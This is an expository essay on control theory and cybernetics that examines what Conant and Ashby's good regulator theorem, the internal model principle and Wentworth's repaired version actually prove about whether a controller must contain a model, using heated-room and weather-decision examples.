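# The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle: must a controller contain a model of its world?

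## Regulators, feedback and three meanings of "model"

A regulator, or controller, is the part of a system that acts to keep some outcome in a desired state. A thermostat is one, and so is the centre in a cow's brain that keeps the animal's blood at a steady temperature. Two neighbouring fields study regulators in general: cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and control theory, the engineering mathematics of feedback. Each has produced a theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of something outside itself. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the cybernetic version in 1970. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the control theory version, the internal model principle, a few years later.

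A model is useful largely because its owner can try actions out on it before taking them. If regulation required a model of this kind, every regulator, even a thermostat, would contain what a planner needs. Whether the two theorems support this conclusion depends on the meaning of "model" in each, which differs between them.

### A heated room

Control engineers call the thing under control the *plant*. In a room heated by a radiator, the plant is the room, including its air, walls and radiator. The target is the temperature the occupant wants, here 20 °C. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the target, which in this case is mostly cold weather but could also be an open window. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) assumes throughout that outside considerations have already fixed the target. An incubating room has to be hot and a refrigerating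 room cold, and the theory of regulation does not determine which target to choose.

Some invented numbers will help. Suppose that in each hour the room loses a tenth of the gap between the indoor and the outdoor temperature, and that the radiator valve has settings from 0 to 5, each step adding one degree an hour. With *x* for the indoor temperature, *d* for the outdoor temperature and *u* for the valve setting,

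*x* (next hour) = *x* + 0.1 (*d* − *x*) + *u*.

On a freezing day (*d* = 0) a room at 20 °C loses 2 degrees an hour, so a valve setting of 2 holds it there.

A *policy* is the rule that gives a controller's action for each situation. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines it more exactly as a mapping from the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each action. Zhu also notes that a policy plays the same role as a controller in engineering. An ordinary thermostat has a very simple policy, which turns the radiator on below 20 °C and off above it.

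That thermostat works by *error feedback*, control that responds to the measured gap between the outcome and the target. A smoother version sets the valve in proportion to the gap, say *u* = 0.4 × (20 − *x*). Its well-known defect is that the room settles short of the target. On the freezing day it settles at 16 °C, because a gap of 4 degrees produces a setting of 1.6, and a room at 16 °C loses exactly 1.6 degrees an hour. Raising the factor from 0.4 to 0.9 brings the room up only to 18 °C. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes the general situation, in which error feedback by itself can shrink the final error only by reacting strongly to every small gap.

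The usual fix is an *integrator*, a component that adds up past errors and sets the valve according to the running total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. So if the room temperature settles, it settles at 20 °C, and the total stays at the value that supplies the missing 2 degrees an hour. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which are common in industry, contain an integrator.

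### Entropy as a measure of steadiness

A proof about the best regulator needs a measure of success, and Conant and Ashby chose entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and the 1970 proof relies on this fact. In the room, thermometer readings that are 20 half the time and 19 or 21 a quarter of the time each have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Readings that are always 20 have an entropy of 0, and so do readings that are always 12. Entropy measures only scatter, so a steadily cold room scores as well as a steadily warm one.

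Ashby had linked regulation to information well before this. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 7* (2019) reprints his example of a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the heat or cold it was exposed to.

### Reacting to the error and reacting to its cause

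Error feedback can act only once the room has begun to cool. A controller with an outdoor thermometer can act sooner by following the rule *u* = 0.1 × (20 − *d*), which sets the valve to 2 when it is 0 °C outside and to 1 when it is 10 °C. In the idealised room, the indoor temperature then stays constant. Engineers call this kind of control feedforward.

*Adding Boiler Controls to an Existing Boiler in Multifamily Buildings*, a guide from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a method used in real buildings called "outdoor reset" control, in which a fixed curve sets the temperature of the boiler water according to the temperature outdoors. The right slope and height of the curve depend on how fast the building loses heat, so installers measure the air temperature in a sample of apartments for a few days, preferably in the coldest part of the season, and readjust the curve.

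Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate the same contrast with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When a stream of ice-cold air is driven past the cow, however, a sensitive recorder in the brain registers a rise in temperature with no fall before it, because nerves in the skin have already responded to the cold. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. From then on they discuss cause-controlled regulation, though they add that much of their argument also holds for error control.

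Their verdict needs some qualification. UCSB's *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of textbook slides on process control, agrees that perfect control by feedback is impossible in theory, since the controller acts only after the outcome has strayed. But feedforward requires measuring the disturbance and having at least a crude model of how the plant responds to both the disturbance and the control. It can't counteract a disturbance that nobody measures. With the outdoor rule alone, the valve would stay where it was while an open window cooled the heated room. Error feedback counteracts a deviation whatever its source, so engineers normally combine the two. The boiler controls in the PNNL guide can do so crudely, with indoor sensors that shut off the boiler when the apartments get too warm.

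Wonham says that error feedback with the right internal model reduces the error to exactly zero, but he means the error that remains once the loop has settled. Conant and Ashby count every reading, including those taken while the room was still cooling, so the two claims do not conflict.

### Three senses of "model"

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model of a system when its actions are a function of the system's states, so that each state has one fixed action. Call this a *mapping model*. The outdoor rule makes the controller a mapping model of the weather. Its owner can look up the valve setting for any outdoor temperature, and can also work out the outdoor temperature from the valve setting. But the owner cannot work out from the rule how the room behaves. A draughtier room that loses a fifth of the gap each hour and has a radiator twice as strong needs the same outdoor rule, *u*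 = 0.1 × (20 − *d*). Yet if the heating goes off for four hours on a freezing day, the original room falls to about 13 °C and the draughty one to about 8 °C. The rule depends only on the ratio between heat loss and radiator strength, so neither can be worked out from the rule alone.

The internal model principle concerns a different kind of model, a *signal model*, which is a part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics of the *exosystem*. The exosystem is the process that generates the disturbances and the reference signals a controller must follow. If the outdoor temperature is constant, the exosystem's next value equals its present one. An integrator behaves the same way when the error is zero, since its total stays constant, and Wonham gives it as the familiar example of an internal model. If the outdoor temperature instead rises and falls every 24 hours, the matching component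 is an oscillator with a 24-hour period, which keeps oscillating when the error is zero. With this component, a controller could raise the heat in step with the cold of each night without an outdoor thermometer. But it would still contain no prediction of how the room would cool with the valve shut.

That prediction comes from a *transition model*, which gives the next state for every state and every available action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation, within a stated error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the heated room, the transition model is the equation above, including both the 0.1 and the strength of the radiator. With this model, one can predict what any valve setting would do at any indoor or outdoor temperature.

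Machine-learning researchers use "world model" in more than one of these senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition and require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network holds the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. That position alone does not include the result of turning left. Richens and colleagues set this usage aside because they want a model that an agent could plan with.

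### Why planning needs the transition model

*Search*, or *planning*, means comparing the predicted results of several possible actions before choosing one. Suppose the occupant of the room goes out for six hours on the freezing day and wants 20 °C on returning, for as little heat as possible. The transition model gives these predictions:

| Plan for the six hours | Heat supplied (degrees) | Temperature on return |
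|---|---|---|
| Valve at 2 throughout | 12 | 20.0 °C |
| Valve shut for four hours, then at 5 for two | 10 | 20.1 °C |
| Valve shut for five hours, then at 5 for one | 5 | 15.6 °C |

A planner picks the middle row. To do so it also needs the other two rows, which describe actions that nobody takes. Neither the outdoor rule nor the integrator can supply those two rows. Six-hour predictions need no separate model, since Richens and colleagues point out that when the next state depends only on the present state and action, applying a one-step model repeatedly is enough to predict what happens under any policy.

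A model that only forecasts is not enough. Zhu observes that a predictor with no action among its inputs averages over whatever behaviour its training data contain, which limits its use for planning. For example, the log of a well-regulated room shows 20 °C every hour, and a forecaster trained on that log could predict 20 °C every time without error. It would make the same forecast for the third row of the table and be wrong by more than four degrees. Like the record of Ashby's better water bath, the log of a good regulator contains little of the evidence needed to build a transition model.

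Some controllers search as they run. In model predictive control, the controller compares sequences of actions over a limited future, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the comparison with fresh measurements. Search can also happen beforehand. An engineer might work out the best valve setting for every combination of indoor and outdoor temperature, store the results in a table and install it in the controller. In machine learning, as Zhu describes, developers can train a policy inside a learned simulator, and the policy then produces actions without further planning. These controllers don't search as they run, although a model shaped all their actions.

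### "Model-free", and a model that lies unused

A controller labelled *model-free* may still contain a model, because the label describes how people designed or trained it. Zhu applies the label to methods that learn a policy, or estimates of how good actions are, directly from experience, without explicitly building a predictive model of the environment. Li and colleagues cite evidence from Wijmans and colleagues of map-like representations in navigation agents trained with model-free methods, and Richens and colleagues think that evidence of implicit world models in model-free agents is growing.

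The two questions are easy to confuse with an industrial PID controller. According to the UCSB slides, feedback control does not require a mathematical model of the process, while Wonham finds an internal model in the PID controller. Both are right, because the engineer needs no transition model of the plant to install the controller, and the integrator inside it is a signal model of a constant.

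A controller can contain information that it doesn't use. In the heated room, the outdoor temperature *d* can be calculated from two successive indoor readings and the valve setting between them, since *d* = *x* + 10 × (*x* next hour − *x* − *u*). If the room went from 20 to 19 °C with the valve at 1, the outdoor temperature was 0 °C. Any controller that stores those three numbers therefore contains the outdoor temperature, even if it never does the calculation and sets its valve by the latest reading alone.

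Li and colleagues address both halves of this problem in their definitions. They call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not have read it directly from the network's input, since otherwise the model would be attributable to the data. They call it "causal" only if the network's output, or some aspect of it, depends on it. They imagine a network whose internal state has two parts, only one of which affects the output. An observer could find a good model of the world in the other part, but that model would not be causal.

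We can tell these cases apart by intervening. Li and colleagues describe a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text, so the network was using the information. The equivalent test for the room is to overwrite the stored outdoor temperature and see whether the valve moves.

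For transition models, the distinction leaves three possibilities. A controller may contain no transition model. It may contain one that somebody with full access could extract but that the controller does not use to compare actions. Or it may be a planner, which uses a transition model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses among them accordingly.

### The question and the evidence

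The question is whether a controller that pursues a goal by error feedback, without search, must still contain a transition model that it or someone else could use for planning. Because the question is about necessity, proofs are the natural place to start. A theorem applies to every controller that meets its assumptions, so disputes are about whether real controllers meet them and what "model" means in the conclusion. Li and colleagues, for instance, doubt that the 1970 good regulator theorem is immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings.

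A single built machine that regulates well without a transition model is enough to refute the claim that every good regulator must contain one, provided that nobody can show the machine has one implicitly. Built machines suit this test because their designers know what they put in. Biologists have no blueprints for cells and animals, so they have to infer what is inside from recordings and from responses to disturbances new to the organism. Trained neural networks fall in between, because researchers can inspect every number in them but nobody chose those numbers one by one. Researchers commonly examine them with *probes*, simple functions fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether it predicts some feature of the environment. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the information.

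## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

By 1970, scientists and engineers were building models of many things they wanted to control. Conant and Ashby list the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. They wanted to rule out the possibility that such systems could be controlled without a model. Their abstract states that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and that making a model is therefore necessary. The paper became a classic. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary on it for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, presents today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics.

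The proof is short and its main steps are correct, but it establishes much less than the abstract promises.

### The set-up

Conant and Ashby start from a five-part scheme by Sommerhoff. *D* is the set of disturbances, *S* the set of events in the regulated system, *R* the set of events in the regulator, and *Z* the set of possible outcomes. *G* is the subset of good outcomes in *Z*. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. *S* covers the movements of bird and gun, *R* covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and *G* contains the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird.

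A disturbance produces an event *s* in the system and an event *r* in the regulator, which together determine the outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). A regulator is good if the outcome falls in *G*, the set of good outcomes, whatever the disturbance. Conant and Ashby write this condition as ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(*G*)]φ, where φ maps disturbances to system events and ρ maps them to regulator events. In reply to a post by the mathematician John Baez, *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016) explains this unusual notation as a game in which the regulator must respond to each of a disturber's moves with a move that leads to a good outcome.

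Then they change the measure of success. They consider two options, a small root-mean-square error, which is the usual measure of how far a number is from its target, and a small entropy *H*(*Z*). They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. From here on, "successful" means that *H*(*Z*) is as small as it can be, and the proof does not use the set *G*.

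The proof also leaves out the disturbances. It takes as given the probability *p*(*S*) of each system state and describes a regulator entirely by *p*(*R*|*S*), the probability of each action in each state. These probabilities form a table with a column for every state, and each column adds up to 1. The best regulator is the one whose table gives the lowest *H*(*Z*).

### The lemma and the theorem

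The main step is the lemma that, in an optimal regulator, all actions with positive probability in a given state lead to the same outcome.

For example, suppose the system's state *S* and the regulator's output *R* can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the four states are equally likely, and the outcome *Z* is (*S* + *R*) mod 4, the remainder when the sum is divided by 4. If the regulator always outputs 0, then *Z* equals *S* and has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. If it outputs 0, 3, 2 and 1 in states 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, *Z* is always 0 and its entropy is 0.

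Now suppose the second regulator tosses a coin in state 3 to choose between actions 1 and 2. Action 1 still gives outcome 0, but action 2 gives outcome 1. Outcome 0 now has a probability of 7/8 and outcome 1 a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is 0.54 bits. The entropy falls to 0.34 bits if the regulator uses action 1 three times in four, and returns to 0 if it always uses action 1.

The general argument is the same. If, in some state, a regulator uses two actions that lead to different outcomes, it is not optimal. Moving a little probability to the action whose outcome is already likelier overall, while leaving the rest of the table unchanged, makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it.

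The theorem follows in one more step. By the lemma, all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state have the same result, so it can keep one and drop the others without changing the outcomes. Once this is done for every state, the table contains only ones and zeros. The regulator now has one fixed action for each state, which makes it a function *h* from *S* to *R*, and it is still optimal. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator. They say it is a model of the system in the sense that its actions are the system's actions seen through the mapping *h*.

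To keep the proof short, they assume that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities. The small system breaks this assumption, because one optimal regulator holds the outcome at 0 and three others hold it at 1, 2 and 3. The proof doesn't need the assumption, since neither step compares one optimal regulator with another. The post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also concludes that the assumption is unnecessary.

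### A copy, a constant and a coin

In the system with *Z* = (*S* + *R*) mod 4, the word "model" fits rather well. The regulator needs a different action in each state to keep the outcome the same, so every optimal regulator is a copy of *S* with the labels changed, and an observer could work out the state from the regulator's action alone.

Even this regulator does not contain a description of how the system responds to actions. Another system could have the same states and actions, but an outcome of 0 if *S* + *R* is divisible by 4 and 1 otherwise. The rule that outputs 0, 3, 2 and 1 is optimal there too. But if someone overrode the rule and used action 0 in state 3, the outcome would be 3 in the first system and 1 in the second. The two regulators are identical, so nobody could discover this difference by studying them.

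Next, let *S* take the same four values with equal probability, let *R* be either 0 or 1, and let *Z* = *R* × *S*. A regulator that always outputs 0 is optimal because it makes the outcome 0 every time. It is a function of *S* because it assigns one action to each state, but the action is always the same and so carries no information about the state. By the 1970 paper's definition, this constant is a model of the system.

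Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) gives a similar example from golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator then fixes the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees, and the angle is a function of the hole's location only because it never changes.

The constant is not the only optimal regulator for *Z* = *R* × *S*. When *S* is 0, the product is 0 whatever the regulator does, so its action in that state makes no difference:

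| Regulator | Action when *S* = 0 | Action when *S* = 1, 2 or 3 | Entropy of *Z* | Function of *S*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Detector of zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin-tosser | 0 or 1 at random | 0 | 0 | No |

The coin-tosser is an optimal regulator, but it is not a function of *S*. The theorem implies only that one could replace it with an equally good regulator that is a function of *S*, such as either of the other two.

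The table also shows how narrow the meaning of "simplest" is here. Thobani explains it as the lowest *H*(*R*|*S*), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. This is 0.25 bits for the coin-tosser and 0 for the other two. But the detector of zero needs a sensor and the constant needs no input, so an engineer would hardly call them equally simple. Thobani adds that a noisy regulator might take less work to design than a noiseless one.

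### From "every" to "the simplest"

The coin-tosser is a counterexample to the title of the 1970 paper, which makes a claim about every good regulator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that even on its own terms the paper fails to prove its title, because it shows only that some good regulators are models. They credit Baez and John Wentworth, who has since repaired the theorem, with noting this in blog posts in 2016 and 2021.

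Conant and Ashby also knew this. Directly after the proof, they write that the theorem does not rule out equally successful regulators that are not models, and that these are all "unnecessarily complex". The abstract also includes the word "simple". Only the title and the closing discussion omit the condition.

I think this is one of the less serious objections to the paper. Randomness that makes no difference to the outcome is a minor exception, and a reader could add "apart from pointless randomness" to the title without losing much. The constant regulator is a more serious objection because it meets every condition in the theorem, including simplicity, but isn't a model in any ordinary sense.

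### How weak a model can be

Conant and Ashby devote a section to the meaning of "model". Their examples start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, followed by a relief of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural point in this series where the objects stop being models. They also consider Hartmanis and Stearns's definition for machines, in which one machine corresponds to another only if matching inputs take matching internal states to matching next states. A regulator that met this definition would have to reproduce the system's dynamics.

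The definition in the theorem is much weaker. It only requires a function *h* such that ρ(*i*) = *h*(σ(*i*)), where *i* is an input that reaches both the system and the regulator, σ(*i*) is the system's event and ρ(*i*) is the regulator's. It does not involve internal states, and *h* can be a constant. Conant and Ashby concede that with so many definitions available, one could make almost any assertion, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believe their own choice is natural enough to avoid this objection.

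The word "isomorphic" in the abstract is harder to defend. Conant and Ashby require a one-to-one mapping when they introduce the term for groups, but their theorem does not guarantee one. The mapping is one-to-one for *Z* = (*S* + *R*) mod 4, because that system needs a different action in every state, but not for *Z* = *R* × *S*.

A regulator can also be a mapping model and still regulate badly. The regulator that always outputs 0 in the first system is a function of *S*, but it leaves the entropy at its maximum of 2 bits. Any device that responds in a fixed way to each state is a mapping model.

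A short 2021 note on what the theorem means for artificial intelligence, *good regulator theorem*, compares it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Conant and Ashby's "model" is what researchers in that field call a policy. In model-based reinforcement learning, "model" means a transition model, which the theorem's regulator doesn't have. Model-free methods also look for the best action in each state, so they too produce "models" in the 1970 sense. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind of method, though people often cite it as an argument for model-based ones.

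*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Knowing how good a policy's outcomes will be is enough to act well, and a good estimate of each state's value can provide that knowledge without a model of the environment.

Being a model is also different from containing one. The theorem is about which action goes with which state, and the post on generalizing it calls such a result behavioural rather than structural, because it doesn't constrain the regulator's internal workings beyond the actions they have to produce. Yet *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation suffices for consciousness, describes the theorem as proof that a good regulator must contain a model, and accepts that claim entirely. Its example is a thermostat, which it credits with a model of the room's temperature "in the relevant sense".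 That is true in the 1970 sense, because the thermostat's action is a function of the temperature, but a thermostat with its wires crossed would also have a model in that sense.

### Low entropy and reaching a goal

A regulator can keep the entropy of the outcome at 0 and still miss its target, as with the steadily cold room. Of the four optimal regulators in the first system, one holds the outcome at 0, one at 1, one at 2 and one at 3. All four give an entropy of 0, but if the wanted outcome is 2, three of them fail every time.

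Minimizing entropy can even work against the goal. Suppose any outcome except 0 is good in the system with *Z* = *R* × *S*. A regulator that always outputs 1 succeeds three times in four, and its outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. The optimal regulator has an outcome entropy of 0 but never succeeds. The 2021 note on the theorem gives a similar example of an agent that could regulate optimally by closing its eyes, because it would then always end up in the same state.

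Entropy also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A room that is at 18 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a room that alternates between 5 °C and 35 °C. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the measures can disagree, but expect them to agree in most cases where the outcome is a number. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have seen keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as a matter of choice.

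This objection undermines the word "good" in the title, but the mathematical result still holds. If a regulator always passes the original test, in which the outcome must fall in *G*, then every action it uses in a given state leads to a good outcome. It can therefore keep one of those actions for each state and drop the rest. The resulting regulator is again a function of the state. This proof is shorter than the one with entropy, and the conclusion is just as weak.

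### Time

The theorem covers only a single step, in which a state occurs, the regulator acts and an outcome follows. In a heated room, by contrast, the temperature that results from this hour's valve setting is the starting point for the next hour.

Conant and Ashby say that their variables may depend on earlier times, so the theorem also covers regulators with memory if the sets are defined suitably. For example, *S* could be the weather over a whole day and *R* the full series of valve settings for that day. But because *p*(*R*|*S*) may depend on all of *S*, the valve setting at dawn may then depend on the weather in the evening. The best regulator in the theorem would have a perfect forecast, and a controller that has to act hour by hour may be unable to match it.

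Conant and Ashby also allow the probabilities of the states to change slowly, as with the seasons, in which case the best mapping changes with them. But the proof does not cover a regulator whose own actions affect which states come up next, because it holds *p*(*S*) fixed while varying the regulator.

### A regulator with a complete view

The table *p*(*R*|*S*) can assign a different action to every state, so the regulator must be able to distinguish all the states, which few real regulators can do. The post on generalizing the theorem gives an example where the original theorem does not apply, in which the regulator receives only five bits of a ten-bit state.

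The lemma is false in such cases. In the earlier example, *Z* = (*S* + *R*) mod 4, a regulator that can tell only whether *S* is even or odd is left with two equally likely states. Any action then leaves two equally likely outcomes, so the entropy cannot fall below 1 bit. The rule "0 if even, 1 if odd" achieves this minimum, with outcomes 0 and 2 each occurring half the time. If the regulator instead tosses a coin between actions 0 and 2 whenever *S* is even, and still takes action 1 when *S* is odd, the outcomes are still 0 and 2, half the time each, so this regulator is also optimal. But in state 0 its two actions lead to different outcomes, which the lemma rules out.

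The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, since the rule without the coin is just as good and is a function of the state, but the general case needs a new proof. According to Wentworth and the same post, the original proof does carry over if the regulator's inputs, whatever they are, are enough to reconstruct *S* exactly. The set-up also assumes that the state and the action together determine the outcome, so it doesn't cover a draught that was left out of *S*.

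### Does the theorem cover error feedback?

Conant and Ashby have a low opinion of error feedback because of how information reaches the regulator. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the explanation that an error-controlled regulator learns about disturbances only through the error, which it tries to hold at zero. As its control improves, it therefore receives less information about them.

Conant and Ashby nevertheless maintain that the theorem applies equally to error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation. In their diagram of error control, the disturbance acts on the system, the system's event reaches the regulator, and the system and regulator together produce the outcome. They add that the modelling is stronger in cause-controlled regulation, where the system and regulator respond to the same input.

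For a single pass round the loop they are right, if the weather is fixed. Suppose the outside temperature in the earlier heated-room example stays at 0 °C. Let *S* be the present room temperature *x*, *R* the valve setting *u* and *Z* the room temperature an hour later, which is 0.9*x* + *u*. The rule *u* = 20 − 0.9*x* sets the valve to 2 at 20 °C and to 2.9 at 19 °C, and in both cases the room is at exactly 20 °C an hour later. The rule is optimal and is a function of the temperature, as the theorem requires. But a thermostat's action depends on the temperature by design, so the theorem isn't needed to establish its conclusion for this kind of controller.

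Someone who already knew the form of the room's equation, the outdoor temperature and the fact that the rule reaches 20 °C in an hour could calculate the heat loss and the radiator's strength from the rule. The theorem supplies none of this knowledge, and the systems with four states show that in general the optimal rule does not determine how the system would respond to other actions.

Once the weather varies, the temperature an hour later also depends on the outdoor temperature, so *S* has to include both indoor and outdoor temperatures. A thermostat that measures only the indoor temperature lacks the complete view the proof assumes, so it would fall outside the theorem even for a single hour. Over many hours, the temperatures it encounters also depend on its own earlier settings, so *p*(*S*) is no longer fixed. The 1970 proof therefore does not cover ordinary error feedback, which has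 to cope with disturbances it does not measure and act repeatedly on the results of its own actions. Where the proof does apply to a feedback controller, it yields a mapping model but no transition model.

### The corollary about the brain

Conant and Ashby had the brain in mind from the start. If regulation could be proved to require a model, they write, neurophysiologists would know what the brain must do and have the basis for a "theoretical neurology". They wanted a standard for judging the brain like the one that already existed for the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but modern hydraulic engineers know what a pump ought to do and can measure how efficiently the heart does it. Their corollary is that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming a model or models of its environment.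 They end by declaring that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain does this.

The proof does not support this corollary, which is about learning, because the theorem compares finished regulators without any account of how they came about. The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal regulators. Suppose a regulator in the first system uses the right action 99 times in 100 and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. Its outcome has an entropy of about 0.1 bits instead of 0, so the theorem does not apply to it. Brains are noisy, and they can evolve without being perfect.

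Even if the brain were a perfect regulator and could observe its surroundings fully, the theorem would show only that it has a fixed response to each situation, which a set of reflexes could provide. The cow whose skin nerves trigger extra heat when cold air reaches them could satisfy the theorem without predicting anything, as long as it produced the right amount of heat for each air temperature.

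Later writers have nonetheless built on the stronger reading. Thobani cites a 2013 paper in which Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada take the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that can support expectations about the future and simulations of possible futures. In a 2020 paper of advice for new graduate students in robotics, Atkeson cites the theorem to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Both arguments require a model that predicts, but the constant regulator meets every condition of the theorem and makes no predictions.

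## Repaired versions of the 1970 theorem

A constant regulator can satisfy the 1970 theorem because the theorem concerns only which action goes with which state and does not require a regulator to store information. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a condition under which a regulator must store information. The regulator has to reduce its data to a summary before it receives its task, and if the possible tasks are varied enough, the summary has to be a model of the system. Wentworth first makes two smaller changes, to the measure of success and to what the regulator can observe. These repair other faults in the theorem but leave its notion of a model almost as weak as before.

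### Expected utility and partial data

A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility. This restores the target, because a steadily cold room now scores worse than a steadily warm one if the occupants prefer warmth.

The change also makes the mathematics easier. A regulator's expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible observation, so one can find the best action for each one separately.

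The other change removes the regulator's complete view of the state *S*. It now receives only some data *X*, such as a barometer reading, which make some states more probable than others. Statisticians call the resulting distribution, *P*(*S*|*X*), the *posterior*. After data *x*, the expected utility of an action *r* is

Σ*ₛ* *P*(*s*|*x*) Σ*_z* *P*(*z*|*r*, *s*) *u*(*z*),

where *u*(*z*) is the utility of outcome *z*. The data appear only in the factor *P*(*s*|*x*). If a falling barometer and a radio forecast both imply a 60% chance of rain, they pose exactly the same problem and have the same best actions. When several actions are equally good, a regulator could still respond to the barometer with one of them and to the radio with another. Wentworth counts this as unnecessary complexity, as Conant and Ashby did with pointless coin-tossing. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore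 a function of the posterior.

This regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior, discarded the data and acted on the posterior alone, but it doesn't have to compute the posterior. A table that pairs barometer readings with actions would do just as well. So would always taking the same action, if that action is best for every posterior.

### A summary made before the task is known

The main theorem adds a delay. The data *X* arrive first, and the regulator keeps a summary *M* of them. A second input *Y* then determines the task, and the regulator chooses its action from *M* and *Y* without access to *X*. People have nicknamed this result the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

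Suppose a caretaker reads the weather instruments each morning, leaves a note and goes home. In the afternoon a colleague finds the note, learns the day's job and has to choose an action. A falling barometer under a clear sky (data set A) implies a 60% chance of rain, and a falling barometer under dark cloud (data set B) implies 70%.

One possible job is a walk across town. Carrying an umbrella costs 1 in inconvenience, and getting wet costs 10. The other is an open-air concert. Moving it into a hall costs 65, and a concert that is rained off in the park costs 100. The expected costs are:

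| Job and action | Data A (60%) | Data B (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, with umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Walk, without umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| Concert in the hall | 65 | 65 |
| Concert in the park | 60 | 70 |

For the walk, the umbrella is the better choice after either data set, so if walks were the only job, the caretaker could leave the same note every day, or none. The concert, however, should stay in the park after A and move to the hall after B. If the note is the same after both data sets, the colleague makes the same choice for the concert both times, which costs 5 more than necessary in one of the cases. An optimal pair therefore needs two different notes.

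This concert would move to the hall whether the chance of rain was 68% or 70%. If the hall cost 69, it would move only at 70%. In general, moving indoors is worthwhile when the percentage chance of rain is higher than the price of the hall, so any two different probabilities lead to different decisions at some price between them. If the hall might cost anything from 0 to 100, the note has to preserve the exact chance of rain.

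The same reasoning extends to more than two kinds of weather. A 60% chance of rain could be mostly drizzle or mostly storms. The difference doesn't matter for a concert that any rain would ruin, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to take down a tent that only a storm would damage. With enough such tasks, the note has to preserve the probability of every kind of weather, which is the whole distribution.

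Wentworth's general condition is that for any two posteriors the data can produce, at least one possible task has different best actions under the two. He also assumes that the task tells the regulator nothing about the state and, to keep the proof short, that there is only one optimal strategy. Two data sets that imply different posteriors must have different summaries, because some task requires different actions for them. When the posteriors are the same, no task requires different actions, so a summary with no surplus information must be the same for both data sets. Each summary therefore corresponds to exactly one posterior.

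The post *Natural Abstraction* extends this reasoning to the question of when agents with different utilities would all choose to keep the same information. It unifies Wentworth's theorem with an older one by the statistician David Blackwell, who showed that one source of information is at least as useful as a second to every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. For example, a note that gives the exact chance of rain given some instrument readings is as useful as the readings themselves for any decision that depends only on whether it rains.

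### What the summary has to contain

The proof uses optimality and varied tasks to show that the summary contains enough to determine the posterior, and the requirement of minimum information to show that it contains nothing more. Without that requirement, the caretaker could copy out every instrument reading. The colleague could still make the best choice in every task, but would have to work out the chance of rain from the readings.

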